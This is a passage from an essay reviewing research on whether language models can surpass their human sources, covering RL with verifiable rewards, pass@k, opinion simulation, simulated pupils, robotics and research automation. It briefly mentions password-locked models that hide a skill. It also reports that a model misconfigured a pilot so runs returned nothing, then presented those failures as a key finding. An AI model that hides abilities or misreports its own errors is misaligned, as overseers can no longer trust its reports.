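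Using a chain of intermediate models improved recovery, most of all for the largest students. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for an even larger one, and so on.

In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models only on correct answers to easy puzzles, capping the difficulty at various ratings from 800 to 1300. The models improved on average, and often improved even on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

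By contrast, fine-tuning the password-locked models on easy maths problems restored their skill at hard ones. Researchers had installed the skill in those models and hidden it at every level of difficulty at once. In chess, nobody had hidden the solutions to hard puzzles, so the models may have lacked the ability to find them.

The mixture formula suggests another explanation. Champions and club players both solve easy puzzles, so a correct answer is hardly any evidence that a champion gave it, and fine-tuning on thousands of such answers does little to make a model play like a champion. The models also had to choose a move without writing out any reasoning. Some of them may have had the right features for a difficult puzzle but not enough computation to work through the moves that follow.

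## Whether reinforcement learning reveals skills or builds them

Reinforcement learning doesn't need champion-level demonstrations, because the model makes its own attempts and a program rewards the successful ones. If this training mostly brings out skills the base model already has, then a reasoning model's successes are evidence of what it learned from its authors. If the training builds new skills, those successes may be only weak evidence of what the model learned from them.

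Reinforcement learning can build skills from scratch. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, began with random moves and became superhuman without seeing any human games. The dispute is about language models, which have already trained on human text before reinforcement learning begins.

### Learning from checkable answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known numerical answer or programming tasks with tests. Training on one problem works as follows:

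1. The model writes a group of solutions, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of better-than-average solutions become more probable and the tokens of worse ones less probable.

GRPO, a widely used version, makes the comparison with this formula, where rᵢ is the reward for solution i:

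Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its value is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every value is zero, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the rewards.

In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out that a reward for the final answer gives the earlier tokens no reward of their own. Training therefore reinforces everything in a correct solution, including the false starts. A reward of 0 or 1 also carries at most one bit of information, whereas a written solution may carry hundreds, so the model needs a great many attempts.

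Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model happens to write. If a base model finds a champion's idea once in a million attempts, the idea will appear in about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts, so training will almost never reward it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is why language models differ from Go programs. There are too many possible texts to explore from scratch, so training has to begin with a model that already writes sensible solutions, and most of what that model tries will resemble what it wrote before.

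### Counting repeated attempts

To find out what reward training adds, researchers need to know what the base model could already do, and its score on a single attempt understates this. They therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

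Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number of samples, n, count the number that are correct, c, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, the estimate for k = 5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the earlier formula would give 67%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. The formula with combinations is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

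When k equals n, the estimate is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, so the extra precision disappears. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the right-hand end, which matters most in this debate, is the least precise part.

The table shows the chance that a model solves a problem at least once, depending on its success rate per attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
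|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 56% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.03% | 0.8% |

A test of 256 attempts is too short to distinguish a skill that a model lacks from one that it shows once in a million attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate that 256 failures in a row show only that the success rate is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

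Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability, because some correct answers are lucky. Many of these studies use the AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with reward-trained versions of them on maths, programming and problems involving images. For programming and images, the starting models had already received some fine-tuning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

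More training widened the gap. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, did on new competition problems as its training with GRPO continued.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved very few problems that their starting models didn't. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming tasks, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those. The programming solutions are unlikely to be lucky guesses, since a program has to pass every test.

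To check for lucky answers in maths, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 24 of these had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Their standard may have been generous. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct gets the right answer, 73, only because two mistakes cancel out. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905.

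Yue and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect new ability when training adds it, which strengthens the evidence that reward training added very little in these experiments.

The case that reinforcement learning reveals existing skills is strong for problems like these, but the base model already solved them fairly often. A skill that the base model shows only once in 100,000 attempts would be missing from its results, just as a skill it lacked would be.

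### A few borrowed words

If reward training only makes a base model's probable solutions more probable, a different way of sampling the base model should have much the same effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, the training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

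They began with power sampling, which favours whole solutions with a high probability under the base model, much as a low temperature favours probable tokens. On easier problems, it recovered 18% of the gain from reward training. On the AIME, it was no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. So reward training did more than this kind of sharpening could.

The researchers then ran the two models side by side. The base model wrote the solution, but wherever the models' most probable next tokens differed, the trained model's token replaced the base model's. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

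All of these solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Making the base model start with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, achieving 35% of the gain. The word is the same for every problem and gives no information about how to solve any particular one, so that part of the gain must come from skill the base model already had, as when a good prompt improved GPT-4o's chess.

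The later replacements account for another 56% of the gain, and it's harder to say whose skill they represent. These solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 tokens per solution, each chosen by the trained model for that particular problem. A club player would do much better if a grandmaster chose one move in every 25, but we wouldn't credit the club player with the grandmaster's skill. But the base model wrote the remaining 96%, including many of the calculations, and had to make good use of each token the trained model supplied.

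In a sample of successful solutions, 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Others introduced a check of the work so far. In one, the trained model wrote "Wait" after a completed sum, and a check for double counting followed.

Fixed rules couldn't reproduce these choices. Making the base model write "Wait" at certain points reduced its accuracy to 4.5%. In another test, the solutions again began with "Alright", but the base model used its own most probable token at each later disagreement. Accuracy was 14.7%, well below 18.4%, so most of the later benefit came from the trained model's particular choices.

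The base model already had much of the skill, if skill means being able to carry out the steps. If it also includes knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach, reward training seems to have supplied a good part of it. A chess champion's advantage plausibly lies in this kind of judgment, because club players know the same rules and most of the same tactics. However, if most of the borrowed tokens were the base model's close second choices, a small change in their probabilities might have been enough to make the model choose them, without teaching it much.

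Within 256 attempts, the combination using borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 10.7 points. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say that these results don't show that reward training creates solutions the base model could never reach.

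### Much of one gain was formatting

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gain inside a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from before, during and after reinforcement learning to follow the same features throughout. Only about ten features changed much. The ones that became more active responded mainly to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas.

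The researchers report that adding these features to the original model's activations recovered around 80% of the gain. Some of that recovery may reflect better formatting rather than mathematical skill the model already had, because the reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker, which the original model usually left out. The table separates the two requirements.

| Model | Correct and properly marked | Correct, however written | Used the marker |
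|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reward training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Reward training raised the share of answers that were correct in any format by 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Adding the features mostly made the model put its answers where the program checked for them. The experiment is good evidence that reward training brings out the ability to format an answer, but it provides little evidence about mathematical ability.

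Training for 2,000 more steps did improve the model's mathematics, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also identified a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Adding them to the original model recovered only about 6 of 34 percentage points. These features stayed active in the trained model as it wrote out a solution, but faded in the original. On this evidence, reward training made the model use existing features for longer, and adding the features to the original model didn't reproduce that effect.

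Other tests by Du and colleagues support the view that reward training reveals skills a model already has, at least on easy problems. A related model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In another comparison, putting worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly matching the 76.0% from reward training. On the harder MATH-500 set, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while reward training raised it to 61.4%.

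### Longer training on more kinds of problem

People who think reinforcement learning builds skills can reply that most of these experiments were too short and too narrow. In the best-known attempt to address this, ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues concluded that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes the training of a model in this series. Training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It used about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, and took roughly 16,000 GPU hours. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with the current model, which let the model move further from its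 starting point without making training unstable.

Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 14.7 percentage points in maths and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but single-attempt accuracy should improve whether reinforcement learning reveals skills or builds them.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on this study. It gave ProRL's models and their starting model up to 16,384 attempts at each question, depending on the task, and compared which questions each model solved at least once.

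The later of the two ProRL models solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone doesn't explain this imbalance. Some questions that a model rarely solves will be solved in one test and missed in another by chance, but this should produce about as many gains as losses.

The starting model had solved most of the 3,404 questions. ProRL solved 5.7% of the questions that the starting model had missed but failed 6.8% of those the starting model had solved. On these figures, prolonged training let the model solve some new questions but did not increase the total number solved.

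Logic puzzles show reinforcement learning both revealing skills and building them. On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other tasks, the earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. Of the 48 questions that the later model gained, 39 were outside mathematics. We would expect this if reward training adds most where the original text offered little practice.

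### Problems just beyond a model's reach

Nobody knows exactly which skills a commercial base model has already practised, so it's hard to tell whether a skill seen after reinforcement learning is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the training data themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and tested the models on problems with up to 20 operations. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which ruled out lucky answers.

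On problems of the original lengths, reward training improved accuracy on one attempt but not within 128 attempts. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, it could raise the share solved within 128 attempts by as much as 42%. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that real gains require two conditions:

- The original training must not have covered the task heavily, or there is little left to gain.
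- The problems used for reward training must be at the edge of the model's competence, which here meant 11 to 14 operations. The model has to fail often but succeed sometimes.

These results show that reward training can extend a skill, but not that it created one from nothing. The models could already perform every operation and had to learn to chain more of them together. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time would complete a 20-step problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would almost always fail a test that allows 128 attempts. If training raised its reliability to 95% per step, it would solve the same problem 36% of the time. We could call this either a new ability to solve long problems or greater reliability at steps the model could already perform.

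In another experiment directly relevant to rare authors, the researchers varied how often the original training data included a second kind of story, which contained the same arithmetic in a different setting. Each of these examples had only two operations. When they made up none of the data or only 0.1%, later reward training on harder versions failed, but when they made up 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the new setting.

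A chess champion who played in one of every 10,000 games would be far below that 1% threshold. But the figure comes from tiny models, and larger ones seem to keep rare skills better. A champion's games also share their pieces, rules and most of their ideas with everyone else's, unlike the unfamiliar setting in the experiment. Still, the experiment suggests that a model needs some trace of a skill before reward training can develop it, and that this trace can be much simpler than the resulting skill.

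### When a teacher supplies the missing step

Reward training has nothing to reinforce on problems that a model never solves, but demonstrations can help the model start solving them. Cai and colleagues gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem to find those at or just beyond the limit of its ability. They then fine-tuned each model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems and gave it ordinary reward training. They repeated the process three times, choosing new problems in each round.

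Across three sets of test problems, this raised the share solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Reward training alone lowered that share by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts, the new versions solved 226. They also failed about 38 cases that the original models had solved.

This is the best evidence here that a method involving reward training can extend what a model solves, but the original models did surprisingly badly, which is a reason for caution. Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones within 256 attempts, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B base model solved 68% of the problems from 2022 to 2025. An unsuitable prompt or a short limit on answer length could explain part of this gap. If so, the original models might have solved some of the 226 cases under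 better conditions.

The other reason is that the teacher's solutions came from outside the models, which added a more skilful author to the training mixture. The argument about small sets of examples implies that a few dozen solutions are too few to teach competition mathematics, but they may have supplied the particular steps that the models never tried. Reward training could then make those steps reliable.

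Demonstrations can also extend a model's range without reward training. Wu and colleagues trained the same model both ways on the same problems. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reward training reduced it on four. On Minerva, the reward-trained model solved more questions with one attempt (41% to 36%), but the supervised model solved more with 256 (67% to 55%).

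The teacher's ability limits what a model can learn from demonstrations. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), another NVIDIA report, found that fine-tuning on a strong teacher's solutions was very effective, but that surpassing the teacher required large-scale reward training. This doesn't prove that the student discovered anything, since it might surpass the teacher just by making fewer slips. But the finding does make reward training the more plausible route to abilities that no available author can demonstrate.

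### Open problems in mathematics

By 2026, trained systems were solving problems that no author had solved. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

On problems like this one, trained systems do better than every author in their training data, since none of those authors had a solution the systems could copy. The best human author therefore doesn't set an upper limit for a fully trained system, whatever limits a base model's unprompted output. The systems may still depend heavily on those authors' work, for instance by combining ideas that different mathematicians had published separately.

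Such results don't show whether the ability came from the original training on text or from the later reinforcement learning, since the same proof could come about either way. The base model might have already learned nearly every technique that the proof needs, and reinforcement learning might then have made long chains of reasoning reliable. Or reinforcement learning might have produced ways of choosing and checking ideas that appear nowhere in the text.

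One way to test whether reinforcement learning revealed a skill or built it is to give the base model the proof up to a certain point and see whether it can find the next idea in a few hundred attempts. If it could do this at nearly every point, reward training would have added mainly reliability. Any ideas it never found would be the best candidates for something new. The base model would almost certainly fail to produce the whole proof, but that would be weak evidence either way, because a model that was fairly good at every step would also fail over hundreds of steps.

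Even that wouldn't show whether the base model's ability came from the work of a few exceptional mathematicians or from thousands of ordinary textbooks. To find out, researchers would have to train models with and without the exceptional mathematicians' papers, then give both the same reward training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue did something similar when they varied the amount of one kind of story in their small models' training data.

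## Which kinds of human thinking text records poorly

Much human thinking, unlike proofs and chess games, leaves no record that a model can train on. Some people write very little, and some skills, like tying a shoelace, are hard to put into words. Scientists usually publish their results without the hunches and failed attempts that led to them. Because these gaps have different causes, a model may overcome some but not others.

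### How well models reproduce human variety

Secretorum complained that people who write a lot are an odd sample of humanity. In the mixture formula, someone who never writes has a weight w(a) of zero. A model might still predict that person fairly well, because novelists, nurses and relatives write about people who don't write, and most people agree on most things with someone who does. One way to check is to have a model answer questions in the roles of many different people and compare the spread of its answers with the spread in a real population.

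Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, did this with word associations. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and each person had answered twice. The repeated answers matter because a wide spread can arise in two ways. Everyone may waver between the same few colours, in which case they all have much the same idea of the word. Or one person may always choose grey and another always red, in which case their ideas differ. Murthy and colleagues scored the second kind of variety for each word:

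d = (1/n) Σₛ |ΔE_internal(s) − ΔE_population(s)| / √2

Here n is the number of people, and ΔE measures how different two colours look. The internal value compares one person's two answers, and the population value compares different people's answers. The score is zero if a person's two answers differ as much as different people's answers do. The human average was 15.82.

The researchers simulated 150 people with each model, either by raising the temperature or by describing a person's race, gender, home town, age and job in the prompt. No model reached the human score. Raising the temperature helped little, as one would expect, because it makes each simulated person less consistent as well as more different from the others. Surprisingly, putting irrelevant or scrambled text in the prompt increased variety more than describing a person did, so a demographic description evidently does little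 to specify how an individual thinks.

In a second task, people and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Based on people's answers, the estimated probability that a population held more than one concept of the same word was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. The estimates for most models were lower, and models generally did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

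Murthy and colleagues found that models with alignment training, which rewards answers that people or other AI systems prefer, were generally less varied than similar models without it. But nearly all the models they compared had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and they excluded the one base model, Llama 2, because it gave so many invalid answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much variety the original training on text had preserved.

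### Where the variety is lost

Comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions gives a better answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 59 economics questions from a Pew Research Center survey, using two methods. In emulation, a model answered many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers added up the answers. In estimation, it directly predicted what share of people would choose each option.

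The table shows the average error, measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey.

| Model family | Emulation, base | Emulation, fine-tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were much better at emulation, while most of the fine-tuned models were somewhat better at estimation. So fine-tuning did not erase the models' information about the range of human opinion, but it made them worse at reproducing that range when they answered as individuals. This is another case where a model's default behaviour doesn't show everything the model represents.

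In absolute terms, the base models did only about as well as giving every option an equal share, which would have produced an error of 0.271. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, such as "somewhat agree" instead of "strongly agree", they beat the equal split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

The base models also preserved the pattern of disagreement between groups such as Democrats and Protestants. Groups that were far apart in the real survey tended to be far apart in the simulation, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but the differences were only about 70% of their real size. The fine-tuned models roughly doubled the differences, which turned the groups into caricatures. The wording within their answers was also 8 to 14 times as repetitive as the base models', even at a temperature of 1.5.

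On this evidence, most of the loss happens in fine-tuning, though the original training seems to flatten group differences somewhat. The survey dates from 2019 and the models' training text runs to 2024 or later, so some of the error may reflect changes in opinion. Nobody yet knows which stage of fine-tuning is responsible. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model may be playing a helpful assistant who is playing a survey respondent, so every respondent sounds a bit like the assistant. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning makes outputs less random. The researchers couldn't test base versions of the leading commercial models because companies don't release them.

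None of the groups in this comparison consisted of people who write little, so the comparison doesn't directly test Secretorum's claim. A base model could match Democrats as a whole while misrepresenting those who never post online.

Fine-tuning can also bring a model closer to the average person while making it less varied. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had 77 open models choose which of two objects was more like a third. They used the answers to map each model's concepts, then compared these maps with one built from the judgments of 12,340 people. Models with instruction tuning were among the closest matches, though some of their advantage may come from following the task instructions better than base models do. The human map pools everyone's answers, so a model could match it perfectly without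 representing how any unusual person thinks.

Even people who publish a great deal are hard to imitate in depth. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models the opening chapters of new novels by well-known novelists, including Stephen King, and had them continue the story. The models copied the novelists' style better than their narrative structure. Descriptions of a novelist's life and personality helped little and sometimes made the imitation worse. This is modest evidence, because the study used only five novels and a language model was the main judge, but it fits the earlier point that recognising or copying an expert's manner is easier than having the expert's ability.

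### Why models make poor beginners

Beginners are common, but they rarely write down what they are thinking as they struggle with a problem. Most written solutions in chemistry or arithmetic come from experts, who already know the answer.

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared GPT-4.1 with ten students who spoke their thoughts while solving chemistry problems. After a student had said only "Two atoms", the model was told to continue as a novice, and it began a complete step-by-step solution. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more neatly from what came before. Giving the model more information about the problem made this worse.

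The model also overestimated the students. It put their average chance of getting the next step right at about 69%, or 83% when it had the extra information, but they succeeded about 36% of the time. It was barely better than chance at predicting which steps they would get right.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that the cause is training text full of polished expert solutions. That is plausible, but they tested two models fine-tuned to be helpful and no base model, so fine-tuning could have caused much of the problem, as it did with opinions.

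*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil was supposed to keep a particular misunderstanding, for instance about subtraction. Pupils that broke character usually did so by knowing too much. In the subtraction lessons, 67% of the errors involved knowledge or methods the pupil shouldn't have had, and 12% involved a pupil recognising or correcting its own misunderstanding. The researchers chose only conversations with at least one such error, so the figures don't measure how often models break character overall.

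The researchers then replayed cases in which a pupil had known too much. When GPT-5.3, the model behind the original subtraction pupils, received only the teacher's last question, it made a similar error 61.7% of the time. When it also received the earlier conversation, the rate was between 70% and 90%, depending on how they presented the conversation.

Under the mixture formula, a longer conversation with a confused child should raise the probability the model assigns to the next speaker being a confused child, but the opposite happened. One explanation is that the model's training to be helpful overrides its imitation of the child as the teacher keeps pressing for the right answer. Another is that conversations between teachers and pupils usually end with the pupil understanding, so even a model trained only to predict text would write a child who improves.

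More capable models generally made fewer of these errors, which suggests they are better at imitating ignorance. But extra reasoning didn't help. With the earlier conversation included, GPT-5.5 broke character more often on high reasoning than with reasoning off.

*StudentSim* (2026) mentions a study in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) tries to avoid such problems by having the model predict in the third person what a particular learner will do next, instead of playing the learner. This resembles estimation in the opinion study, where fine-tuned models did better at estimation than at emulation.

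Maia-3 also played too strongly at low ratings, even though it was trained on a great many weak players' games, so a shortage of records of beginners can't be the whole explanation.

### What most people have in common

Much of human cognition differs little from person to person, so a model could learn about it from almost anyone. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is an ambitious attempt to capture it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, on records of psychology experiments written out as text. The records covered 160 experiments, more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices.

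Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, in all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared. Its average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, and the specialised models' was 0.56. Llama's loss before fine-tuning was 0.58, so a model trained on general text was already nearly as good as the specialised ones. However, all the language models were given a participant's earlier choices, and continuing a pattern doesn't require much insight into how that person thinks.

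Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or changed the experiments' instructions, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on some of the tasks they tried. People could hardly have behaved normally without reading the instructions, so Centaur was probably relying partly on statistical patterns in the answers. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people typically manage about seven. The simulated pupil has the same problem, because human memory limits affect nearly everything people write but are seldom stated in the text.

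Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, compared a language model with brain scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences. They ran the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B, a small base model, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They then tried to predict the response at each small location in the brain from a handful of those features and how unlikely the sentence was under the model.

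The autoencoder had about 32,000 features in nested groups. The first group had to reconstruct the model's activations as well as it could by itself, and each later group reduced the remaining error. Early features therefore captured broad properties, such as whether a text describes a place or people's emotions, and later ones captured finer details.

The first 128 features, which are broad and make up only 0.4% of the total, best predicted responses in the brain's language areas. Many features were useful for all eight people, and a small number were useful for only one or a few. Features chosen to predict one brain location also predicted others fairly well, with an average score of 0.61 in the same person's brain and 0.49 in someone else's.

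So a model trained on text represents some of the same broad distinctions that people's brains respond to. The rarer features may still matter to human thought. Each location in a scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, which blurs fine distinctions, and 200 sentences can't cover many unusual ideas. Scanning eight volunteers as they listen to short sentences also can't show how a champion or a physicist differs from everyone else.

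### Skills without words

Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* describes Moravec's paradox as the observation that high-level reasoning takes an AI system little computation, while basic sensing and movement take a great deal. Another reason to expect this pattern in language models is that people write about what they find difficult, and almost nobody needs instructions for easy movements such as picking up a sock.

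Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested the idea directly by having general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, during which it could write notes and code for later use. It then made ten attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

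OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack.

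Moravec's paradox predicts much of this. A model can work out a melody or a sum exactly and turn it into a list of movements, while laundry bends and slips in ways that are hard to describe. The conveyor task fits less well, because it is mostly physical and Astra never failed it. Success may depend more on whether the objects are rigid and in predictable places.

Every model also walked the robot to its goal on every attempt at the navigation task. This result is less impressive if a separate controller, trained to walk, moved the legs. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised a pretrained controller.

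The paradox is weakening quickly, including on real robots. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. Astra tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every system designed specifically to control robots, although most real-robot tasks in the company's index remain unsolved.

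These results refute the strongest version of the claim, that a system trained mainly on human writing can't handle the physical world. They are weaker evidence that writing itself contains the skill, because the models can interpret camera images, so they weren't trained only on text, and they can correct their mistakes by watching what happens. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an earlier Astra model that painted a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, but needed five rounds to do it.

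A skill that people can't put into words may still leave another kind of record. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator explains that somebody operates a robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. Robots learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter from video demonstrations alone, though he had expected both tasks to require a sense of touch. Much like the record of a chess game, a recording of someone's movements shows what an expert did, even if the expert could never have explained it.

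### The steps that researchers don't publish

Scientific papers have the opposite problem, because they explain a lot, but mostly about what worked. A paper rarely describes the ideas its authors rejected before starting, or the odd result that turned out to be a software bug. If research judgment consists largely of deciding which ideas to reject and which results to distrust, a model could read every paper in a field and still learn little of it.

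The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, met that standard in November 2026.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives more detail about the previous month's round. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment testing other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably suspect the set-up first,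 having made similar mistakes, but few people publish botched pilot experiments.

In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts and still produced a cluttered one, while a human designer made a simple one. The finished charts don't show what their designers considered and cut, which may be harder to learn than what they kept.

Other studies find that models' output stays close to existing published work. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with several models and found that the ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas. Zampa (2026) found that AI research agents in economics did better on topics with a dense existing literature, while human papers showed no comparable pattern. One would expect this difference if the agents rely on published examples more than people do.

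Missing records are only one possible explanation. Epoch's employees know their organisation's standards and purposes from working there, while a model has to infer them from the files it receives. Research tasks are also long, so one bad decision early on can spoil the rest of the work. The models were generally better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, even though that work also has many unpublished steps.

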